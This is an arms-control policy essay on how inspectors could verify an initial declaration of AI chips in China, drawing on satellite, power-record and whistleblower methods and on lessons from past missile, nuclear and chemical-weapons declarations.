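Since May 2025, the US Congress has been considering a law that would require such checks. The Chip Security Act would make exporters fit advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that helps to detect diversion. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required location verification before any covered chip was exported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the bill.

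The revised bill is looser. Its mechanism could be facility inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the committee's text for requiring only "periodic" audits, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips out of sight. The criticism is fair, although the Commerce Department could still make the visits unannounced.

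In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

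By July, senators were planning to add the bill to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time for a package of chip measures in the defence bill. The chip bill had not become law by then. If it passes, it will apply only to chips exported after its deadlines, so it will not help count the chips already in China.

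On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to track their chips with Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that chips are where they should be. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, less than 2% of the about 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells Nvidia had sold outside China by late 2025.

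The new rule is most likely to help with chips outside China, such as those that Megaspeed and similar companies rent to Chinese customers. Those companies want more chips, so they have a reason to accept the rule, unlike the holder of a smuggled server in Shanghai. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that it would gladly adopt the tool if that helped to get shipments approved.

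### Beijing's back-door objection

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain back doors, hidden ways for the United States to bypass their security features. Nvidia strongly denies that they do, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Software experts say that Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its chips' security. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) describes the location feature as an optional update that customers install themselves. In July, Beijing also attacked the US plan to put the chip measures in the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

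Beijing has grounds for concern about how Nvidia provides location checks, although the checks are not back doors in themselves, because signing a random number when asked does not give anyone control over the chip. Fleet Intelligence sends data, including how heavily each chip is used, to an American company that answers to the US government. Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install, and says the program only reads data and cannot change the server's settings. Chinese engineers can check that program, but checking the chip's built-in software and circuits is much harder. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks built into chips, and the American side would have the same worry about Huawei.

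The two governments could avoid most of this dispute for a one-time count. A Chinese technician could run the identity check on a disconnected server, using software that both sides had examined, and inspectors could verify the signatures on a separate computer at the site. Nvidia would have to supply the certificates and reference values beforehand but would receive no data.

For continuous monitoring, Baker and colleagues describe devices outside the chip that both sides could vet, such as sensors that measure power use or taps that read the traffic between chips. Engineers could fit some versions to existing hardware, including Chinese chips. Much of this equipment still needs development, as do tamper-proof enclosures for servers, so an agreement that began soon would have to rely on ordinary seals and cameras.

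### What inspectors should not see

A data centre contains secrets unrelated to the number of chips. Baker and colleagues are most concerned about AI models, data and code, which a thief can copy. A company that has spent billions of yuan training a model will not let foreign inspectors connect equipment to a server that holds it.

Before a test, the operator should move the work to other machines, remove the server's storage drives, clear its memory and start it from a clean drive. The inspectors need only the serial numbers, the speed, the memory size and the result of the identity check.

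Inspectors can also learn sensitive information from the building itself. The cables between racks show how a company connects its chips for training, and its cooling system may be a trade secret. Screens, whiteboards and customers' names on racks are easy to cover, and cameras can point at doors rather than workstations. Power readings are more sensitive than they appear, because they can help show what kind of work the chips are doing. Counting the chips doesn't require these readings, so inspectors should not bring power meters.

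Operators will also worry that inspectors might plant something. To address this, inspectors could bring two identical test computers and let the host choose which one to take apart. They would use the other for the inspection and leave it behind, so it cannot carry data out.

Military sites need stricter rules, but inspectors could still count the chips there. The host could bring the servers to be checked to an empty room near the entrance, so that inspectors need not see the main hall. Inspectors would then need a way to confirm that the servers came from the positions they had selected, because the host could otherwise present the same few genuine servers repeatedly under new labels. They could seal every rack beforehand, or the host could let one inspector walk the aisles with the other equipment covered.

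## Searching for chips left out of the declaration

Inspectors have to search the rest of the country to find a site that is missing from the declaration, and the methods that work depend on whether the chips are running. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and gives off the same amount of heat, so it needs a strong power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. The same chips stored in boxes need only a dry, locked room. Serial numbers missing from the declaration may show that undeclared chips exist, but not where they are.

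### Heat, power lines and cooling towers

Satellites can identify the largest data centres fairly easily. Scher and colleagues point out that sites with more than 10,000 H100e typically have a large footprint, electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. An owner could bury the lines, but digging the trench would take a long time and would also be visible in satellite images.

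Analysts can also use satellite images to estimate the size of a site. Epoch AI estimates the power and computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centres from high-resolution images, permits and knowledge of how companies build such sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not enough. Foreign analysts probably see fewer permits in China than in the United States, so they would depend more on the images. The same method can help check declared sites. If China lists 8,000 chips at a site with enough cooling for 40,000, inspectors should check whether the building also holds undeclared chips.

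Open-source searches still miss many AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had located the buildings that house about 15% of the world's AI chips, although it searched only for large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. A 100-megawatt site can hold around 100,000 H100e, more than 5% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips in China.

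Koopmanschap and Barten consider cooling equipment the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. It becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller:

| Size | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
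| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and the smallest fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would look unusual. Small factories with cooling towers may be more common in Chinese industrial districts, and analysts would have to check this before relying on the towers.

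The computing power that a given cooling plant can support also depends on the type of chip. An H20 is rated at 400 watts, an H100 at 700 and a B200 at 1,000. If cooling and other equipment add the same proportion in each case, a 10-megawatt site could hold 17,500 H20s (about 2,600 H100e) or 7,000 B200s (about 17,500 H100e). Hidden B200s are therefore much harder to find than H20s with the same computing power.

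### The test behind the 10-megawatt threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The figure is based on one study from 2025, in which Joshua Clymer tested a classifier (software that sorts sites into data centres and other buildings). It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

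Those four were the only sites below 10 megawatts in the sample, and none was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable, since a classifier that finds 40% of them would still miss all four about 13% of the time.

The perfect score above 10 megawatts offers limited reassurance because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites were in the test. If there were 20, a classifier that misses one large site in seven would still have about a one in 20 chance of finding them all. Inspectors would also have to rule out ordinary buildings flagged by mistake, of which there would be 1,000 if China had 200,000 buildings of the right size and the software wrongly flagged one in 200.

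Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The result is best read as what one researcher could find with open methods when nobody had disguised the buildings.

### Power records

A grid company can see a 10-megawatt customer in its records, but it can't tell from the load what the customer does. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also use that much power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research estimating that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, particularly for China.

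The daily pattern of electricity use helps somewhat to distinguish data centres from other buildings, because a data centre's load stays nearly flat while most commercial buildings use much less at night. The pattern is most useful for finding chips that are training a model, because chips that answer users' requests are less busy at night. It hardly helps at 100 kilowatts, because a great many ordinary businesses that use refrigeration or operate around the clock have similar loads.

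Power records would be most useful against a Chinese company that is hiding chips from Beijing. China's main grid companies are state-owned, so the government could get the records quickly. If the government itself were hiding the chips, it could remove a customer from the records, describe a data centre as a factory, or generate power away from the grid. Inspectors would then have to compare the records with satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary may use an unusually large amount of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all aluminium smelters to make sure nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre.

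### Deliberate concealment

The 10-megawatt threshold offers little assurance if a state tries to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out with full confidence, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They estimate an upper limit of about a million H100e from the number of chips worldwide that analysts cannot trace to an owner. This limit seems too low for China because Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million H100e to the country as a whole, without showing which buildings they are in.

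Other sensors help mainly once a particular site is under suspicion. Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in finer detail than satellites can, but they need permission to enter Chinese airspace. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, even when the machinery is underground, but only from nearby. Intercepting internet traffic is unlikely to reveal a training run, because most of the run's data passes between chips inside the site.

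The sea is a possible hiding place because water provides free cooling and blocks the view from above. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a large model on 100,000 H100e on the seabed. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing undersea cables could easily supply. A Chinese company, Highlander, already operates small commercial underwater data center modules off Hainan.

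Repairs are the main obstacle to running a large cluster on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day. Many such faults require someone to clean or replug a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule underwater. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would be expensive and take a long time.

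Teague and colleagues find that a working underwater site would be hard to detect. At the depth of current modules, natural variation in sea temperature would usually mask its heat. Underwater microphones would need to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, which would usually put them inside China's territorial waters. Construction would be easier to notice, because only about 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables. Construction may already be finished when the baseline inventory is taken, but analysts could still search old satellite images and ship-tracking records for it.

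Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings more likely hiding places than the sea, because technicians can reach the machines and deliveries attract less attention. This seems right, so inspectors should spend most of their effort on land.

### Following chips instead of looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than data centres partly because remote detection is weak. A developer might divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites and train one model on all of them. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes and less than the threshold in Clymer's test. Even if dividing the work raised the cost by 30%, Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to cheat would pay it. Computing power per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a site with the same computing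 power becomes harder to detect.

Searching for buildings also turns up many irrelevant ones. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Some of these buildings run classified government networks, and their owners would resist a visit that had nothing to do with AI chips. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the processors for AI chips, so inspectors could monitor production there.

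This argument is strong for tracking new chips but weaker for a baseline, because the chips have already left the factory, some of them under false papers. Production records can show that 50,000 chips are missing but not where they are, so somebody still has to find the building that holds them. Scher and Thiergart themselves recommend monitoring both chips and the construction of data centres.

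A search for buildings could also find undeclared chips without proving a violation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes an evader who collects thousands of chips in small groups, each below the reporting threshold. The MIRI draft treaty bars these groups from working together over a network, but a single group would look legal to an inspector. Hiding 10,000 H100e this way would take at least 625 groups of 16. Inspectors would have to find several groups and show that they have the same owner or work on the same task.

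### Chips in storage

Stored chips don't draw power or produce heat, so none of the remote methods can detect them. If a packed server with eight H100s takes up a cubic metre, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 cubic metres, or about 3,100 square metres of floor when stacked four metres high. They would fit in one ordinary warehouse, and a satellite image of lorries arriving there would not be evidence of hidden chips.

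On the other hand, chips in boxes cannot train a model. To use all 100,000 at one site, the owner would need roughly 100 megawatts of power and the cooling to match, which satellites have a good chance of detecting. Inspectors therefore have another chance to find hidden chips when the owner starts using them. That chance would be much smaller if the owner divided the chips among many small sites, or swapped them for declared chips and moved the declared ones elsewhere. Cameras and seals at declared sites should make the swap harder.

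Until then, inspectors depend on people who know about the store, such as the workers who packed the servers, the drivers, the guards and the officials who signed the lease.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies in China

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. States could start these last three with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

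They treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, since a careful state could evade both. But evasion usually takes more people, any of whom might reveal it. An underground or disguised data centre, for example, costs more than an ordinary one and needs more builders and suppliers.

Training a large model has also involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the workers who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed. More importantly for a baseline, a dozen people could look after a store of chips.

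How well these methods would work in China depends on who is hiding the chips. If a company is hiding them from Beijing, Chinese police can question its managers, and whistleblowing should work well because the government can offer rewards and protection to employees who report the company. Scher and colleagues suggest that national leaders present whistleblowing as a patriotic or humanitarian duty, which would probably help.

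If the government is hiding the chips, an employee who tells foreign inspectors takes an enormous risk. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents and data that bear on national security. Between 2010 and 2012 it broke up a network of CIA informants and killed or imprisoned many of them. A reward would mean little to an engineer who could not leave the country with their family. The agreement could require China to make reporting to inspectors legal, but few people would trust that promise if the government was already breaking the agreement.

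Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward anyway, because governments would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were widespread. That fear could motivate a researcher working on a secret model, but is less likely to motivate a warehouse guard, who may see only boxes, or an officer who regards the chips as a sensible reserve in case the Americans cheat.

Inspectors could lower the risk to each interviewee by routinely speaking in private to everyone at a declared site, including electricians and drivers, so that nobody outside the room would know who had said something useful. The best questions would be about particular facts. A technician asked whether China has a secret data centre is likely to give a rehearsed denial, but it is harder to prepare everyone for a question about where 60 servers went last March. Inspectors could then compare the answers with the loading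 records. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could employ citizens of third countries as interviewers, which might reduce Beijing's fear that the interviews were a way to recruit spies.

Some useful witnesses are outside China. Brokers in Singapore or Taiwan who sold smuggled servers may know where the servers were first delivered, and prosecutors can offer them lighter sentences in exchange for the addresses. These may be years out of date, but they are a better starting point than a map of all Chinese warehouses.

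Intelligence agencies can recruit informants and intercept messages without China's consent. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without depending on other countries. Scher and colleagues want states to start gathering intelligence before the agreement begins, so that they have some idea of where to look when the declaration arrives. But an agency that is confident an undeclared store of chips exists may be unable to say why without exposing an informant, and other countries cannot easily check its claim.

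### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to an undeclared site that one side finds suspicious. It lets a government act on secret information without publishing it, because inspectors can check the site directly. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors inside a large data centre would easily recognise it by its rows of racks and cooling equipment. In a warehouse, they would have to open boxes to find chips.

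The notice period matters much more for stored chips than for running ones. A store of 5,000 H100s would fill 625 servers and weigh about 81 tonnes, which a few lorries could remove overnight. If the same chips were running, technicians could remove them too, but they would leave behind transformers, pipes and cables. A day's warning might therefore be acceptable for a suspected data centre but would ruin the inspection of a warehouse, unless somebody watched the exits from the moment of the request. Inspectors stationed in the country could get there within hours in many regions, and satellites could help in clear weather.

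Challenge inspections depend on good information about where to look, because visits chosen at random would be unlikely to find undeclared chips. If one of 2,000 warehouses holds them and inspectors visit 50 a year at random, they have a 2.5% chance of finding that warehouse in a given year. If an informant narrows the list to 20, inspectors can visit all of them.

China would want to limit such visits, especially to military bases, because the United States could use them to look at things unrelated to AI. But if only a few visits were allowed each year, each false alarm would use up one of them, and if military bases were exempt, China could hide undeclared chips there. As a compromise, China could cover other equipment, and inspectors could check only rooms and containers large enough to hold servers. Even then, finding a warehouse empty would show only that the chips were not there that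 day.

### The MIRI draft's timetable

The timetable in Appendix D of the MIRI draft starts with the largest clusters. It calls for locating clusters above 10,000 H100e on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest in the second year.

The first deadline is realistic for sites that China is willing to name. The industry ministry already counts 52 facilities with more than 10,000 chips each. Probably fewer than 52 exceed 10,000 H100e, since 10,000 H20s amount to only 1,500 H100e. Officials could hand over the addresses on the first day, although counting the chips would take weeks.

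The deadline for clusters above 1,000 H100e is tight but possible with preparation. Suppose 300 of the 1,129 facilities on the Chinese government's monitoring platform are that large. Inspectors would need 34 teams, each visiting one site a day, to cover them all between day 1 and day 10. A new inspection body would have those teams only if governments had hired and trained them beforehand. Undeclared sites of this size draw only about a megawatt, and ten days is far too short to search power records and satellite images for the whole country.

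By day 100, the search would have to find clusters as small as about 13 servers. Satellites and power records are nearly useless at that size, so success would depend on sales records and on owners coming forward. A hundred days might be enough to register most honest owners but not to find the others, and even two years would not be enough to find them if the state was helping them.

The order of the deadlines makes sense because the largest clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. But it gives owners a reason to break up clusters. Inspectors should find an undeclared cluster of 5,000 H100e by day 10, but if its owner splits it into ten clusters of 500, the deadline moves to day 100. Inspectors could discourage this by banning the movement of chips from the first day.

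### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips. It estimates that if China began competent preparations a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for later detection. These figures are quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group.

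That median applies to a future world with many more chips. The world total would have to exceed 100 million H100e for 1.5 million to be at most 1.4% of it. That is about five times Epoch AI's count of roughly 20 million for the end of 2025. The same percentages of 20 million give 20,000 to 280,000 H100e.

A small share of the world's chips can be a large share of China's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the scenario, says that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and concludes that the United States could be confident of monitoring at least 98.5% of China's. This does not follow if the 98.5% is a share of the world's chips, as it is in the quoted estimate. ChinaTalk estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100e in China, so 280,000 hidden H100e would be about 16% of the country's stock.

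The estimate may also be too low for an agreement that began soon. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone is 660,000 H100e, more than twice the top of the rescaled range. Most of these chips are probably in use at ordinary companies rather than hidden in secret stockpiles, but they are already missing from the sales records the search would rely on.

There seems to be no published estimate of how long a hidden project would escape discovery. Astral Codex Ten's figure of more than a decade is for how long a secret project would need to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden chips.

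Suppose *n* people know about the undeclared chips and each has the same chance *p* of revealing them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that the secret lasts *t* years is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*nt*</sup>. The table compares a store known to 12 people with a working project known to 300.

| People who know | Chance that each reveals it in a year | Still secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
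|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| 12 | 1% | 89% | 55% | 30% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Nobody knows the right value of *p* for China, and people do not act independently, since one arrest could frighten all 300 into silence. Still, a store of chips could plausibly stay secret for a decade under conditions in which a working project would probably be exposed within five years.

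If the two governments keep the declaration confidential, people working at an undeclared warehouse can't tell whether it is listed, so they may not know they have anything to report. Inspectors could set up a telephone line that takes any address where someone has seen AI chips, and check each address against the declaration themselves.

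## How earlier arms agreements checked first declarations

Governments have given inspectors initial lists of their missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons, and several of these lists turned out to be incomplete. Inspectors could usually check the declared items within months, but omissions often took years to discover, and some were discovered only after a government had fallen.

### Missiles at agreed sites

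The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, each side listed its missiles, launchers and support equipment site by site as of 1 November 1987, and updated the list in mid-1988. The first lists had 1,836 Soviet and 859 American missiles. After the updates, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Missiles are large and fairly few, so both governments knew almost exactly how many they had.

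Under the INF Treaty, inspectors checked each side's declarations in 60 days, from 1 July to 29 August 1988. A team of up to ten named the site it wanted to see only after arriving in the country. The host then had an hour to stop missiles from leaving that site and nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors could watch the exits and look inside any building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a banned item.

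These rules would work less well for chips, because a chip fits in a drawer, while few rooms or vans can hold a missile. The rules also required the host to stop movement only at the site the inspectors had named, not at every site at once. In the Soviet Union, inspectors had about 130 sites to visit, with an average of 14 missiles each. At the pace they kept there, they would need about 17 months to visit the 1,129 facilities on the Chinese government's monitoring platform, and most of those probably have far more than 14 chips.

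The START I treaty on long-range missiles and bombers began in a similar way. Willford (1997), in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, reports that American teams carried out 73 inspections in the former Soviet Union between March and June 1995, while teams from the former Soviet states carried out 36 in the United States. The two sides postponed one inspection because of nearby fighting in Chechnya. The American inspection agency grew from 40 people in February 1988 to more than 840 by the end of 1996. It used the more than three years between START's signing and its entry into force to carry out mock inspections. Inspectors would have less time to practice if an agreement on chips took effect quickly.

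The INF inspections missed 72 SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe. According to Arms Control Today's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), the Soviet Union had given 24 each to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany two years before it signed the treaty. The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that the United States learned of them only in March 1990, when it questioned Moscow after an East German news report. In *The SS-23 Issue*, Congressman Hyde (1990) complained that five months before that, the Soviets had declared that they had destroyed their SS-23s.

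Moscow argued that it had broken no rule, because the transfers came before the treaty and the three allies had not signed it. Washington accused it of negotiating in bad faith. The 72 missiles would have added only about 4% to the Soviet total. A treaty between just the United States and China would have the same weakness, because a Chinese company could sell its chips to a partner in Malaysia before the baseline date and keep using them. Requiring each side to list its transfers abroad over the previous few years would make this harder to hide.

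### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material. In October, South Africa gave the agency a list of its material as of 30 September. The agency's member states asked it to verify that the list was complete, which meant reconstructing about 15 years of production.

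The inspectors concentrated on a plant that had made highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, between 1978 and 1989. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant concentrates this isotope in its product and leaves depleted uranium behind, so

*uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses*

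If a country hides some of the product, the two sides of the equation will not match. They did not match in South Africa, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), but the reason was innocent. The plant had measured its depleted uranium much less carefully than its enriched uranium, because depleted uranium was worth little.

Such an error can easily equal the material needed for a bomb. A hundred tonnes of natural uranium contains about 710 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant misjudges the uranium-235 content of its depleted uranium by 0.03 percentage points, the account will be wrong by about 30 kilograms. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for one weapon (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

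South Africa had kept many records from the 1970s, although the agreement required it to preserve them for only five years. The inspectors compared production logs with transfers between plants and with electricity use. In September 1992, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the list was incomplete.

Six months later, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes six finished bombs and an unfinished seventh. The government had melted down their uranium and returned it to the civilian authority by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. The list could therefore be right about the uranium without revealing the weapons programme. In 1992 the inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of nuclear tests, although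 South Africa had dug two test shafts there in the 1970s before abandoning the site.

After the announcement, the IAEA examined thousands more records and reduced the discrepancy to a level it considered normal for such old data. By September 1993 it had carried out more than 150 inspections and concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. This took nearly two years, even though the government opened every site the inspectors asked to see, and a discrepancy at a second enrichment plant was still unexplained.

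Three of the obstacles in South Africa would probably recur with chips. Officials withheld shipping papers to protect the foreign companies that had sold them uranium, just as Chinese buyers might protect smugglers. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because staff considered it ordinary metal, and a chip factory may likewise fail to record rejected dies. Officials had also destroyed most of the classified weapons documents by the day before de Klerk's announcement.

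### North Korea and Iraq

North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from its equipment and waste. One isotope in plutonium steadily decays into the element americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago someone purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to several operations in different years. As Baker recounts, the inspectors concluded that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it claimed.

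American satellite images also suggested that North Korea was hiding two waste sites. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to visit them. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but without access to the waste they could not determine how much plutonium was missing.

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while a secret weapons programme operated in adjacent buildings. Other governments discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a special commission to check.

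Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons. Foreign suppliers' records helped to end the denial by showing that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for culturing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In August, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes defected, and Iraq handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. Sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and Samsung could expose a false Chinese declaration in a similar way.

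Iraq also shows how such an account can mislead. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its weapons without keeping good records, so it could never prove they were gone. The United States and its allies treated the gap in the account as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003, but found no stockpiles. Chips that burned out and went to a recycler years ago would leave the same kind of gap.

### Chemical weapons in Libya and Syria

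Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the declared stock. In late 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, the new government reported more mustard agent, including several hundred filled artillery shells. The addition was small compared with the original declaration, but it had stayed hidden for seven years.

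Syria's declaration was much worse. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention in 2013 and later amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying the OPCW, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Other countries destroyed all the chemicals that Syria had declared and shipped out in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. This work did not establish whether Syria had undeclared chemicals or facilities.

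After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors look for chemical weapons that his government had not declared. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations and that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. Of the 26 questions inspectors had raised about the declaration since 2014, 19 were still open in May 2026. That month, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus.

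By October, Syria had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had also begun destroying bombs, for the first time since 2014.

Even a cooperative government may be unable to produce a complete list. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff (2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate, partly because Israeli airstrikes had complicated the search. Items can also disappear from sites the OPCW already knows about. The Syrian army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders went missing from one such site near Aleppo.

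### America's missing plutonium

In 1996 the U.S. Department of Energy published an account of the plutonium the U.S. government had made or acquired since 1944. The chapter *DOE Facilities* puts the total at 111.4 tonnes, of which 12.0 tonnes had left the stock. Some of that had gone into nuclear tests and waste, but the chapter *Plutonium Removals* lists 2.8 tonnes of it as "inventory difference", the gap between the quantity in the books and the quantity staff measured.

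The gap was 2.5% of all the plutonium, or enough for 350 bombs at the 8 kilograms that the IAEA assumes for each. The government had strong reasons to look after this material and published the gap voluntarily, but its account still needed correcting. According to the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, the department later found much more plutonium in its waste than it had reported in 1996, partly because it had underestimated production losses. Records from the first 25 years were also incomplete.

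An honest Chinese declaration could also be wrong by a few per cent. If China has 1.8 million H100e, as ChinaTalk estimates, an error of 2.5% would be 45,000 H100e. Plutonium declarations can be wrong because the material sticks to pipes and ends up in sludge, so people have to estimate its quantity by measurement. But officials can count chips exactly once they have located them, so honest mistakes would come mainly from forgotten servers, unreported resales and undocumented scrapping.

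### Which lessons apply to chips

The six foreign cases differ in how long the omissions stayed hidden and how they came to light:

| Country | What the first declaration left out | Time until it came out | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 72 missiles given to allies | 2 years | News from East Germany after its communist government fell |
| South Africa | Its former weapons programme | 17 months | The president's announcement |
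| North Korea | Some of its plutonium production | Less than a year | Samples and satellite images |
| Iraq | Biological weapons | 4 years | Import records, then a defector |
| Libya | Filled artillery shells | 7 years | A new government |
| Syria | Bombs and rockets | 12 years | A new government |

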